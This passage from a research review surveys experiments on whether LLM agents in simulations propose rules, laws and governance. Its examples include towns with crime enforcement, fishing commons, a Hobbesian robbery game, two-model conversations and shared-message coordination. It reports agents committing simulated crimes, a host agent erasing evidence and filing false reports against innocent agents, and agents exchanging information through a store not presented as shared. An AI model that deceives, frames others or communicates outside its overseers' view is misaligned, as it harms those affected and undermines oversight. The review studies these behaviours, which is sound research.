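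Prevention worked, as expected, because a refused action can't take effect. Deterrence did not reduce the number of crimes. In the second study, the five runs without enforcement had 191 crimes in total, while the five runs with one version of deterrence had 267 and the five with the other had 260. Few victims walked to the police station to file a report. In the third study, agents could report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. The signed record proved 92% of those reports, compared with 42% without it. Even then, agents who received a penalty typically committed another crime within an hour of simulated time.

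One agent, Anchor, committed 90% of the crimes in the second study and received 54 of the 57 penalties in the third. Its role description told it to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggested physical confrontations. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that Anchor, in its reasoning, treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a drawback. The other nine agents committed 39 crimes without enforcement and 18 or 9 with it, so penalties may have worked on agents whose roles didn't encourage them to fight.

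Grok played Anchor, its most aggressive role, in its own town, but Gemini played Anchor in the mixed town. Losing that role could explain some of Grok's drop in violations. Gemini's Anchor committed only three violations in the mixed town and Claude's committed none in the Claude town, so the violations depended on the model as well as the role. Law-making could also depend on both, with Spark or Flora writing a large share of a town's proposals because their roles called for it.

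Results also varied by chance between repeated runs. In the third study, the five runs with the signed record and identical rules had between 5 and 43 crimes. A difference as large as Claude's 0 crimes and Gemini's 683 is unlikely to be due to chance, especially as Akkil and colleagues saw the same broad pattern when they repeated their runs. But chance could easily explain the difference between 12 new articles in the Gemini town and 15 in the mixed one.

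In the fourth study, the researchers gave the agents a reason to make rules. They divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one organisation host the platform. In some runs, the host let its own agents commit crimes, erased the evidence and filed false reports against the others. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints that agents submitted about real crimes, but it upheld all 55 of its own false reports, each of which penalised an innocent agent.

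The agents had tools for proposing and voting, and most of their roles encouraged proposals. Agents outside the host's organisation, which was cheating, complained more on the second day than on the first, but no agent proposed removing any of its members. At least for Grok, a serious grievance and a working way to propose and vote on laws were not enough to produce that remedy. However, the agents had only two days to work out that the host was dishonest, and Grok's agents had passed few laws in the original study anyway. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also have a stake in the result because they designed the record system that protected agents from the cheating host, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

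## Experiments with scarce resources and conflict

In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' rebuilt town, agents had a grievance against a dishonest host, but none proposed expelling anyone. Other researchers have given agents a more practical reason to make rules, such as a food supply that runs out if everyone takes as much as they like. Agents in these experiments do propose limits, payments and even expulsions. But these proposals may be weak evidence of a model's interest in governance, because a rule is often simply a good way to solve the problem.

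### Why a shared lake needs a limit

Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that maximum. If the lake starts the month with S tons and the agents catch C tons in total, then:

next month's stock = the smaller of 100 and 2 × (S − C)

The stock won't shrink as long as 2 × (S − C) is at least S, so the group can take up to half of the fish. From a full lake, that is 50 tons, or 10 tons each. If every agent takes 12 tons instead, 40 tons remain and double to 80. If they do the same the next month, 20 tons remain and double to 40. In the third month, the agents try to take 60 tons from a lake that holds 40.

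Now suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20. The lake falls to 80 tons, and the group can refill it only by cutting the next month's total catch from 50 tons to 30. If the agents share that cut equally, each gives up 4 tons, which leaves the fifth agent 6 tons ahead and each of the others 4 tons behind. No agent can protect the lake by limiting only its own catch, so each has a reason to want a limit that applies to everyone.

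In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, "Nobody may take more than 10 tons" is still only a norm, since no penalty backs it.

### What agents said about limits

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, turned this lake into a simulation called GovSim. They added two scenarios with the same mathematics, in which agents share a pasture or pollute a river. Each month, five agents running on the same model privately choose how much to catch. The agents then see what everyone took and discuss it in a group chat. A run lasts 12 months unless the resource collapses first.

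The models are now old, and most did badly. GPT-4o lasted the full 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4 Turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other models never lasted that long, and many used up the resource in the first month.

Agents running on the better models often talked about limits. In one excerpt, the five agents have caught 49 tons in total. John points out that the lake will only just recover and suggests a collective limit, and Kate proposes a group limit of 40 tons a month, which is stricter than necessary. In another excerpt, Luke, a newcomer whose instructions describe him as indifferent to the lake's future, takes 40 tons. John asks him to cut back and Luke suggests a meeting to agree on a fishing plan, but neither mentions a penalty.

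Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo sort the messages into eight types. On average, 54% were negotiation (persuading, seeking agreement or disagreeing), though the paper's introduction gives 62%. Another 45% shared facts, identified problems or suggested solutions, and the remaining 1% were excuses or punishment. No type was specifically for proposing rules, so the share of talk spent on limits is unknown. They report that in most conversations the agents settled on limits at or below the sustainable level, even though they almost never discussed punishment.

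GovSim's instructions encouraged the agents to limit their catches. Piatti and colleagues worded them to avoid favouring either cooperation or greed, but they also told agents that they could use the chat to "negotiate and persuade others" about the next month. A character called the Mayor opens each meeting by reading out everyone's catch. The agents had no voting tool, so GovSim belongs at the level of a social theme, although inviting agents to bargain over catches comes close to asking them for a catch limit.

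The researchers also ran the four best models without chat, so the agents could not negotiate an agreement. The share of catches above the sustainable level rose by about 22 percentage points, but average survival fell by only about a month, which could be due to chance. GPT-4o's agents still lasted all 12 months in the fishery, but in the river scenario their average survival dropped from 9.2 months to 2.4.

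Agents also often failed to work out how large a catch would start to shrink the stock. When Piatti and colleagues added a sentence with this figure to each agent's memory, average survival rose by four months. A proposed limit may help partly because it gives the other agents the right number.

Removing the chat can't show whether agents would bring up limits uninvited, because it leaves them nowhere to do so. A better test would keep the chat but leave out the Mayor and the line about negotiating.

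### From theft to a single ruler

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a more drastic solution to scarcity. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people without a government would live in constant conflict and give up their authority to a sovereign in exchange for safety. In the simulation, nine agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo each start with two units of food and ten of land, and eat one unit of food a day. Each day an agent can farm, trade, rob another agent or donate. The victim of a robbery can fight back or concede.

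In all four runs with the standard settings, the agents started by robbing each other and ended up under a single ruler. In the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail, the agents came under one ruler on day 21. Across 85 runs, including many with altered settings, robbery made up 39% of actions before all agents had the same ruler and 4% afterwards. Farming rose from 48% to 74% and trade from 13% to 23%. The researchers interpret this as the agents forming a social contract.

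The prompt had already set out that contract. It tells an agent facing a robbery to reply with either CONCEDE or RESIST, and that conceding will make the robber its "superior" and the agent a "subordinate". It also says the agent should stop resisting only after many losses to the same robber. The general instructions mention superiors who punish cheating in trade. They also encourage the early violence by describing agents as self-centred, freeing them from ethical considerations and directing them to rob when food runs out.

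The simulation's rules also make a single ruler hard to avoid. Concession is permanent, and a ruler who concedes brings all of its subordinates along. Groups can merge but never split, so the number of independent rulers can only fall. As long as agents keep robbing across groups and sometimes concede, they will end up with one ruler. The rules also explain some of the later peace, since subordinates can't act against their superior and a superior gains no status by robbing them.

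The models' choices mainly affected how long this took, and memory made a large difference. When agents could remember only one day, they took more than 90 days on average to unite, and Dai and colleagues also describe cases in which the agents never united. This fits the prompt, because an agent can't concede after repeated losses that it has forgotten. Wiping agents' memories whenever their rank changed also delayed uniting, from 21 days to 36.

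The results also depended on how random the replies were. A setting called top-p restricts a model to its more probable words. With top-p at 0.5, agents only robbed and resisted, so conceding was not the model's most probable response. The concessions that led to a ruler appeared only when replies were more random. Changing the agents' aggressiveness, greed or number had little effect.

The agents could not hold a discussion, so a few weak agents had no way to promise to defend each other, propose a ban on theft or elect a ruler. The experiment contains political choices but no governance talk, and without the option to concede, it would have contained no political choices either. Dai and colleagues, not the agents, described a one-word reply as a social contract.

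### Laws written as programs

GovSim's agents could agree on a limit but had no way to enforce it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) added a way to enforce limits in an extension called GovSim-SelfGovern. Each agent can propose one law per round as a short computer program. The software tests the program on a copy of the simulation and returns any errors, which the agent has two chances to fix. The agents then read a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects before voting. If a majority approves the law, it runs every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

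Each agent now needs 7 units of fish per round, or 35 for the group of five, and drops out permanently if its catch and savings fall short. Rehm compared three lakes. The plentiful lake keeps its capacity of 100, so the group can take 50 units per round. The tight lake shrinks to 65, which allows 32.5, so all five can survive only if they save some of the early surplus. The third lake shrinks to 56, which allows 28, enough for four agents but not five.

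The study ran eight models from four developers five times each in every condition. All eight models were weaker than the best models of late 2026. In the comparison runs, agents could talk but not pass laws. The table shows how often a group completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving, and what the agents' valid proposals were about. Expelled agents do not count as having starved.

| Lake | No starvation, without laws | No starvation, with laws | Proposals: catch limits | Proposals: welfare | Proposals: removing members |
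|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 52.5% | 75% | 54% | 29% | 14% |
| Tight | 5% | 5% | 45% | 25% | 29% |
| Too small | 0% | 2.5% | 39% | 36% | 23% |
| Too small, with a full treasury | not run | 27.5% | 31% | 59% | 6% |

Laws seem to have helped in the plentiful lake, where successful runs rose from 21 to 30 out of 40. But after correcting for multiple comparisons, Rehm could not rule out chance (p = 0.21). One of the nine extra successes came from GPT-5.4 Nano, whose agents never passed a law.

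Across the three main lakes, the agents made 2,171 valid proposals and passed 531. They approved 35% of proposed catch limits and 23% of proposed welfare measures, which shared out resources. They approved only 1.6% of proposed expulsions when the ballot named who would be expelled.

Their votes depended heavily on what the ballot said. In a separate test, Rehm gave the models two versions of a law that removed a member. It passed 8% of the time when the removal was immediate and the ballot named the victim, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. Adding a sentence about priorities could also change agents' willingness to vote for their own removal, from 2.5% when the sentence appealed to self-interest to 91% when it appealed to communal duty.

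Only one of the 40 standard runs in the smallest lake avoided starvation. Its agents passed an "emergency population cap" that removed four of the five, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. The comments in the cap's code describe a fair lottery, but the code ranks agents by how long they have been in the game.

In every round, the prompt explicitly allows the agents to propose rules, or to write PASS if the current ones are sufficient. It also lists what a law can change, including catch limits, accounts, the treasury, penalties and whether an agent stays in the game. The agents' proposals mostly match this list, so the agents should not be credited with inventing quotas, welfare or exile.

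The agents decided how often to use these powers, and their use varied widely by model. Over 15 runs per model, agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 543 valid proposals, compared with 64 on GPT-5.4 Mini and 9 on GPT-5.4 Nano. These counts exclude programs that failed the test, so differences in coding ability could explain part of the gap. The lakes and the invitation can't explain it, because they were the same for every model. Akkil and colleagues found a similar contrast between Claude and GPT-5-mini in their town.

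Agents in the comparison runs did not have this list of powers but could still chat, so their messages could show whether agents propose limits without it. Rehm reports how those groups fared but not how often they discussed limits. Counting messages about limits would not require a new simulation.

### Rules as problem-solving

If agents propose rules simply to solve a problem, their proposals should change when the problem changes and stop when it goes away. Rehm's experiment provides good evidence that proposals change with the problem. When the smallest lake came with 100 units in a shared treasury, proposals to remove members fell from 23% to 6% of all proposals, and welfare rose from 36% to 59%. The agents used the treasury as another way to feed everyone, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members.

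Letting the models reason at length before answering also raised success in the smallest lake to 27.5%, but all eleven successful groups there removed members. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents made only five valid proposals in five runs. All five were laws to remove members, and all passed. Three of the groups avoided starvation. The lake could not feed five agents, so removing members was a grim but correct response to the shortage and doesn't suggest a strong tendency to make laws.

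The total number of proposals fits this explanation less well. Dividing Rehm's totals by the rounds played gives about two valid proposals per round in each of the three lakes, so scarcity changed the content of the proposals but hardly affected their number. The agents may have kept proposing laws because they were invited to in every round.

This comparison has weaknesses. More agents dropped out in the harsher lakes, so the remaining ones may each have made more proposals. The plentiful lake also had a real problem, since nearly half of the groups without laws failed there. Some of the proposals to remove members there could have been punishments for overfishing. None of these studies includes a lake that can't run out of fish, which would show whether agents stop proposing limits when limits have no use.

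*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), by contrast, required agents to make rules whether or not their group needed any. The researchers gave ten openly available models four legal dilemmas about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent had to propose a rule, justify it and vote for one proposal. A winning proposal earned 10 points and a tie earned 5. This is the instructed level, so the 2,200 proposals can't be used to measure how readily the models would raise rules on their own.

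The points gave the agents a reason to seek votes, although the abstract describes them as "spontaneously" forming alliances. The models differed in how they voted and how well they persuaded. When ten different models played together, DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of 120 rounds and Llama 3 won one. Copies of Llama 2 voted for their own proposals 87% of the time when playing each other, while no model did so more than 44% of the time in the mixed groups.

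The agents' arguments are more useful here because the instructions left them open. In the mixed groups, concerns about harm made up 30–40% of the reasoning about the self-driving car but less than 10% in a case about discrimination, so the agents adapted to the problem. Groups of identical models adapted much less. Appeals to fairness often made up more than 70% of their proposals, and harm rarely exceeded 15%. Hota and Jokinen used language models to label these themes and had people check a tenth of the labels. The identical groups' heavy reliance on fairness suggests that the models had a stock way of writing about law, which is what a training prior would produce.

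Models may also have learned the sensible answer in training. Overfishing is a textbook example of a shared resource running out, and catch limits are the standard remedy. GovSim's three scenarios had the same mathematics, yet GPT-4 Turbo's agents lasted the full year in all five fishery runs, one river run and no pasture runs. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery was easier because agents had to track only fish, whereas the pasture, for example, involved both grass and sheep. Familiarity with fishing limits could also have helped.

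A catch limit is therefore weak evidence that a model is drawn to governance, since both reasoning and memory would lead to it. Proposals that can't solve the problem are more revealing. In a sample prompt from GovSim, an agent remembers that Jack proposed a collective fund for lake conservation and unforeseen circumstances, but the fish double on their own and the simulation has no way to spend money on conservation. Jack's fund would make sense in a real fishing village, so the idea probably came from what the model had learned about such places.

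## Agents with no task and almost no setting

The agents in GovSim had a lake to manage, and those in Emergence World had a constitution to amend. Other studies gave agents almost no setting, only a notes file, a shared store of text or someone to talk to. If governance talk came from the models alone, it should appear in these studies too. It does appear in a few places, but most of these models end up on other subjects, and few of the studies count topics.

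### One agent with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran single agents on six models, all of which now have successors. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. The system prompt told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent could save notes that lasted between cycles and send messages to a human operator, who wrote only in reply. It ended each cycle with a private note to itself, and the harness then restarted it with its full history.

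Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Pattern | Runs | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) | An o3 agent designed a search algorithm based on ants, wrote a simulation of it and looked for bugs |
| Self-study | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) | A Gemini agent predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong |
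| Theorising about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) | An Opus agent compared its identity to a jazz improvisation |

Szeider describes three runs in detail and several others in a phrase each, and none of the descriptions mentions laws, votes or how a society should be run. The o3 agent came closest to a social subject when it drew on ant colonies, but it used them for ideas about routing. Its main invention was a "negative pheromone" that steers the search away from bad paths.

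The agents could also have questioned the rules they were under, since the operator would have answered. But Szeider notes that no agent asked for more capabilities or complained about the limits of its tools.

An agent on its own has nobody to make rules for, so these runs can't show what it would do in a group. They are evidence against the idea that models turn to governance whenever they are free to choose a subject, but not strong evidence, because each model had only three runs. A model that wrote about governance in half of its runs would still have a one in eight chance of never doing so in three. Szeider also doesn't list the topics of all 18 runs, so a passing remark about politics could have gone unreported.

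The prompt also suggested topics. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and as existing in cycles, which makes the agent's own existence an obvious thing to write about. The operator's replies suggested topics too. In the Gemini run, the operator said the aim was to see "what emerges when an agent has freedom", and the agent then chose emergence as its first subject. Still, every agent received the same system prompt, and GPT-5 and o3 always built something while Opus 4.1 always philosophised, so the behaviour clearly depended partly on the model.

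### Three agents and a decaying store

*Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026) describes an experiment in which three agents share a store of texts, each saved under a name. In every cycle, the program gives each agent the same system prompt, "You are a curious and creative agent. Explore and play!", followed by the cycle number and an instruction to continue its work. The agents can list the names in the store, read and write texts, and message each other. Each agent can write up to 5,000 characters per cycle. The agents remember nothing from one cycle to the next, and only the store and their inboxes carry over.

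The store and the inboxes also decay. After each cycle, the program scrambles letters and digits with a probability that depends on the age of the text in cycles:

probability of scrambling = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × (age − 10)))

This gives about 3% at three cycles, 50% at ten and 95% at sixteen, at which point the program deletes the text. An idea lasts longer only if an agent reads it in time and writes it again. Agents did this often enough for some invented names to survive almost all of a 100-cycle run, which Jones and Hauert interpret as a simple form of culture.

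They ran this ten times. Half of the groups had two agents on Kimi K2 and one on Gemini 3 Flash, while the others had one each on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi and Gemini. The groups managed the store in three ways:

- In four runs, agents kept adding to a few long texts and rereading them, even though 38–52% of what they read from the store was scrambled.
- In another four, they wrote fresh texts each cycle under a fixed set of headings, such as an overview and a status report, and read them in the next cycle. Only 5–18% of what they read was scrambled.
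- In the remaining two, they created 824 and 1,690 different names, such as "garden_fragment_6_the_breathing_body", and often never opened the texts. The names themselves don't decay, so the list of names worked as a memory.

None of these is a rule. "Agents save each cycle's summary under the cycle's number" is a shared habit in Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, because it contains no "must" and no penalty. The agents may not have needed to agree on it, because the prompt gave all of them the cycle number, and an agent that saw "cycle_46_summary" in the store could continue the series.

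Some agents may also have told the others how to use the store, with messages such as "always leave a summary before you finish", which would be a norm. Such messages probably exist, because Jones and Hauert mention "role allocation" and "coordination protocols" among the things their groups reliably produced. But they identified the three strategies from the flow of data, which shows how agents used the store and not what they told each other to do. They also chose to say little about the content of the texts. The logs are public, so anyone could search them for proposals, votes and councils.

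One of the ten runs is nicknamed "Bureaucrats of the Void", and its most persistent invented or unusual terms include "Court", "Monument" and "Aura-Polis". The agents may have been writing a story about an administration rather than trying to govern their group. The nickname is weak evidence even for that, since a language model invented it to suit the character of the text. The other nine runs have names like "Quantum Weavers" and "Acoustic Geometers".

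The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. When Jones and Hauert tried "Research create play!" instead, agents tended to start with bureaucratic project management or imitation academic papers, though this didn't seem to last. With no directive at all, they were likely to check their inbox and the store, find nothing and conclude they had nothing to do. So there is no neutral prompt that shows what a model does when left to itself, because any instruction strong enough to get agents to act also gives them a hint about what kind of thing to do.

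### Larger groups without a goal

The clearest example of governance talk in a bare setting comes from a much older and weaker model, a small version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) used this model to run ten identical agents on an empty grid of 50 by 50 squares for 100 steps. The agents started with no personalities, memories or task. At each step, each agent wrote a message to any others within five squares, updated a summary of its situation and chose a move. The summary was its only memory.

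Takata and colleagues describe the agents' hashtags as a form of social norm. One agent used "#cooperation" and "#competition" in its first message, a neighbour copied them, and a third agent picked them up when it joined the pair. The hashtags stayed in use until step 34. When the researchers set the message range to zero, hashtags died out quickly, so the convention depended on agents receiving each other's messages. But no agent is reported to have told another to use hashtags, so the convention was only a habit.

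The grid contained nothing, but at step 10 an agent mentioned a hidden treasure, and others joined the search. By step 100, the agent that first mentioned the treasure had recorded in its memory a "hybrid decision-making system" that combined voting with consensus, and an agreement to rotate leadership so that no single agent would control the decisions. In a separate cluster, which was talking about an imaginary bunker and hill, one agent suggested at step 19 that they take turns leading the group for five squares each.

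The treasure hunter's memory contains governance talk in the full sense. Nobody had given the agents a voting tool, a town or a shortage, so the case belongs at the level where agents have only a channel to others. The plot also looks familiar. The model invented a quest and then organised it the way quests are organised in stories and team exercises, which is what a training prior would produce.

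The example comes from one agent in one run. Takata and colleagues print the memory in an appendix to show what memories look like. They don't discuss the voting or count similar cases, so we don't know how often this happened. The memory may also be wrong about the decision-making system, since it records a search for treasure that didn't exist.

This case lacks repetition, but *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of the same world. In each run, 50 agents had written personas, a public feed, private messages and group workspaces, but no goal. In all ten, agents contacted many others at first and then settled into a small number of lasting pairs. Of 37 measures of the worlds, 32 were stable across the runs.

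These measures cover who talks to whom and in what tone, but not whether anyone proposed a rule. Agents that mostly talk in pairs might have little occasion for collective rules, but this is a guess, which could be tested by counting topics. Alisch and colleagues also swapped memories between agents running on the same model. An agent given another agent's memories moved about 60% of the way towards that agent's measured behaviour, slightly further than when it was given that agent's persona. An agent whose memory already describes a voting system would therefore probably keep returning to it, whatever prompted the first mention.

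*TerraLingua* (2026) reports "governance attempts", along with cooperative norms and division of labour. Its agents start on a grid with no institutions, but the setting is harsher than Takata and colleagues' empty field. Energy is scarce, agents have limited lifespans, and the texts they write can outlast them. Like the fishers in GovSim, they have practical reasons to make rules. A set of language models called the AI Anthropologist read the logs and interpreted the agents' behaviour, so the number of attempts depends partly on what those models label as governance.

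### Two copies of a model in conversation

The simplest social setting is a conversation between two copies of one model, where each copy's reply becomes the other's next input. The copies have no surroundings to describe and often no tools. Nobody else is there to change the subject, so a slight tendency toward one subject or style can grow with each reply until it dominates the conversation. Researchers call that dominant subject or style an attractor state.

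Anthropic reported on these conversations in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report about the new model. The copies received prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, they soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence, and most later turned to gratitude, cosmic unity and strings of emojis. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation. The other words Anthropic lists include "eternal", "dance" and "love", and none concerns rules.

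The subject varied with the model. Anthropic ran 200 conversations on each of several models for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations for Sonnet 4 but in fewer than 5% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether the exchange was a performance (46%), Haiku 4.5 discussed the conversation itself (50%), and Mythos Preview discussed uncertainty, especially about its own experience (50%).

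Governance is not among the topics Anthropic discusses, which is fairly good evidence that these Claude models don't usually end up focusing on it. It is weaker evidence about how often the subject comes up, because a count of main topics would miss a model that spent five turns of every conversation on how AI systems should settle disputes and the other 25 on consciousness. Newer models are harder to assess because neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, from June, nor its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, has a section on such conversations.

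Models from other developers behave differently, according to *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post from early 2026. In its experiments, pairs of models received five open-ended prompts, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want", and talked for 30 turns. Copies of one model started with a big question, turned it into a governance framework and then kept refining the procedures. One of their drafts had 15 articles and an annex. The post calls the pair a "policy factory" and says the pattern was roughly consistent across the five prompts.

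At least one model talks about governance even with almost no setting. No town, shortage or group suggested the topic, so sandbox framing can't explain all governance talk. The articles, however, were a document about a question, like one an assistant might write for a user who had asked for a policy, and not rules for the two copies themselves.

GPT-5.2 had a broader version of the same habit. In one conversation, its copies wrote successive versions of a "Growth Contract" for someone's career, although neither copy had a job and each had to ask the other for the details. After GPT-5.2 was told not to design protocols, frameworks or systems, the copies began by chatting about busy calendars, but by turn 22 one was offering a branching procedure for choosing a ten-minute task. This looks like a tendency to turn any subject into a procedure, with governance as one possible result. It also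 fits Szeider's finding that OpenAI's models always gave themselves a project.

A commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes trying the same set-up with the older GPT-4o. Its copies discussed how schools should consult people about AI. They proposed a committee and then an advisory board with members from every affected group, again as advice for an imaginary institution.

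A conversation between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok came closer to producing rules for its participants. The two models invented a colour called "synchroil" and wrote a five-clause covenant to honour it. Sonnet also vowed to point out its own uncertainties. There was no penalty for breaking these commitments, and Sonnet described the covenant "not as rule but as attentional virus". Sonnet later pointed out that the two were stuck in a loop, and the exchange gradually turned into symbols.

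All of this evidence comes from a few conversations, as the post's author acknowledges, and a reader questioned whether the Claude Opus 4.5 conversations had used the stated system prompt. Five prompts can reveal a strong habit such as GPT-5.2's, but they can't show whether another model raises governance in 2% of conversations or 20%.

How a model behaves in an empty conversation may also be a poor guide to how it behaves in a simulated town. GPT-5.2 drafted procedures without being asked, but agents on GPT-5-mini never voted on a proposal in Emergence World. GPT-5-mini is a different, smaller model, and its agents took few actions of any kind, so the contrast may come from ability. The contrast could also mean that writing procedures and running a group are separate tendencies.

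Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, and so did Akkil and colleagues, which allows a closer comparison. Its agents added more articles to the constitution than any other population in Emergence World, but 66% of its free conversations at Anthropic ended with the two copies sending each other single emojis. Since the model was the same, the town must account for much of the law-making. But the town had both hints about governance and things to govern, while two copies in an empty chat share no money, food or files. To separate the effect of the hints from that of the practical need, researchers would have to give a group real work to coordinate and leave out hints such as the town hall.

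## Groups given a task and a way to communicate

Several experiments from late 2026 come close to that test. They give agents work and a way to communicate, but no town, offices or voting tools. The agents write mostly about the work. They sometimes make rules, mainly when one agent's actions interfere with another's, and the rules seldom cover anything beyond that problem.

### Five agents and a message board

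In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a model the same puzzle, which was to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. Each function took six numbers, only three of which affected the output, and an agent could test only eight inputs per function. The agents worked in private workspaces, and each one's score depended only on its own predictions. Perfect prediction scored 1, and answering zero every time scored about 0.5.

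All five agents had the same eight functions, though nobody told them so. By pooling results, they could get up to 40 test points per function instead of eight. In half the runs, the researchers added one sentence to the prompt to tell the agents that "a shared message board is available" and name the tools for reading and posting. They did not ask the agents to use the board, nor did they mention other agents, although the word "shared" implies that there are some.

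The table shows averages over ten runs with the board and ten without it for each model.

| Model | Messages per run | Score without the board | Change with the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.4 | 0.68 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28.5 | 0.63 | +0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 27.7 | 0.65 | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.1 | 0.58 | +0.02 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6.9 | 0.60 | +0.01 |
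| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4.8 | 0.62 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.6 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.1 | 0.50 | +0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0.53 | −0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 0.50 | +0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 0.44 | +0.01 |

Astra, Argon and Sol sent nearly three quarters of all the messages, and only they gained much from the board. Models that did better alone tended to post more, but Argon posted six times as much as Fable even though their scores without the board were similar. In most Fable runs, the agents found an empty board, solved the puzzle alone and posted a summary at the end.

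Three of the four Claude models that Eichhorn and colleagues tested never posted when nobody asked them to. In Emergence World, Claude's agents passed more laws than any other population, but the constitution there required them to take part. The two studies used different versions of Claude, and Eichhorn and colleagues ran every model with little reasoning. Still, the results fit the idea that Claude's agents made laws in Emergence World in large part because they were following instructions.

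Agents also talked more when talking was more useful. Eichhorn and colleagues tested five models, varying the numbers of test points and shared functions. With 16 test points per function, Sol's agents posted about 3.5 messages per run before first reading one from another agent, whether or not they shared any functions. Afterwards they posted 31.8 when they shared all eight functions and 7.7 when they shared none. Sol and Astra posted least when they had 32 test points, and one Sol agent reasoned that 32 was "probably enough".

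The prompt invited Rehm's fishing groups to propose laws every round, and they did so at about the same rate regardless of how scarce the fish were. Sol's agents posted without being invited to, and posted more often when there was more need.

### What the messages did

Eichhorn and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra split the 1,243 messages into 3,326 pieces and label what each piece did, such as stating something, asking for information, telling others to act or promising to act. A piece could have several labels, and no person checked them. Statements made up 92% of Fable's pieces and 94% of Gemini Flash's. Astra and Sol asked for information and made promises more often than Argon did. Argon told others what to do in 18% of its pieces, compared with 9% for Astra and 8% for Sol, and it also made and accepted more proposals.

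None of the labels is specific to governance talk. "Wait before querying!" counts as telling others to act, and so would a proposed rule such as "nobody may query until we have all voted", so we can't tell from the results how often agents proposed rules. The published excerpts are all about data, test points and models of the functions. This suggests that broader talk about running the group was rare, but there are too few excerpts to be sure.

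Argon's agents came closest to organising themselves. Eichhorn and colleagues describe a run in which one agent asked the others to "please HOLD your queries". They waited until the first tests showed which inputs mattered, then divided up the remaining tests. One agent later proposed which inputs affected each other, two more built models of those effects, and an agent combined the models with everyone's data. In a matching Astra run, the agents didn't share results until they had used seven of their eight test points per function, so they had few tests left to plan.

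The request to hold queries is governance talk in a limited sense, because it helped the group decide who would test what and when. In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar it is at most a norm, since it carried no penalty, and it stopped applying once the first results came in. One agent acted as coordinator without being appointed, and only for as long as the puzzle required.

### An empty folder and a hidden store

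The message board hinted that there was someone to talk to, so Eichhorn and colleagues replaced it with a shared folder. The agents' instructions didn't mention the folder, but did tell them to explore the whole workspace. The folder held a note from "Agent 006", whom the researchers had invented, asking others to share their data. The researchers tested Fable and four OpenAI models this way. Sol's and Astra's agents wrote messages in every run where they had four or eight test points per function. Luna's agents wrote none, although 149 of the 150 came across the note.

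When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate. The need for data was the same, so the note made the difference, either by suggesting the idea or by showing that somebody might answer. But agents don't always need a note. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a channel that nobody had intended for communication.

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared store for saving intermediate results, but hid the sharing by presenting the store in the prompt as part of each agent's own workspace. Each agent also received a short arithmetic task, and two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and multiply the result by a number it didn't have, which was 39, the sum of the digits in the other agent's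 task. Either agent could reach the answer, 1,326, only by finding the other's result in the store.

When the prompt included the instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting", agents on GPT-6 Astra read an entry written by another agent in all 50 runs, and both agents in the pair submitted the right answer in 49 of them. Without the instruction, agents read another's entry in only 1 of 50 runs. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently and got the same two counts. All of the paired agents looked in the store at the start, when it was empty, and the instruction made them look again after their partner had saved something.

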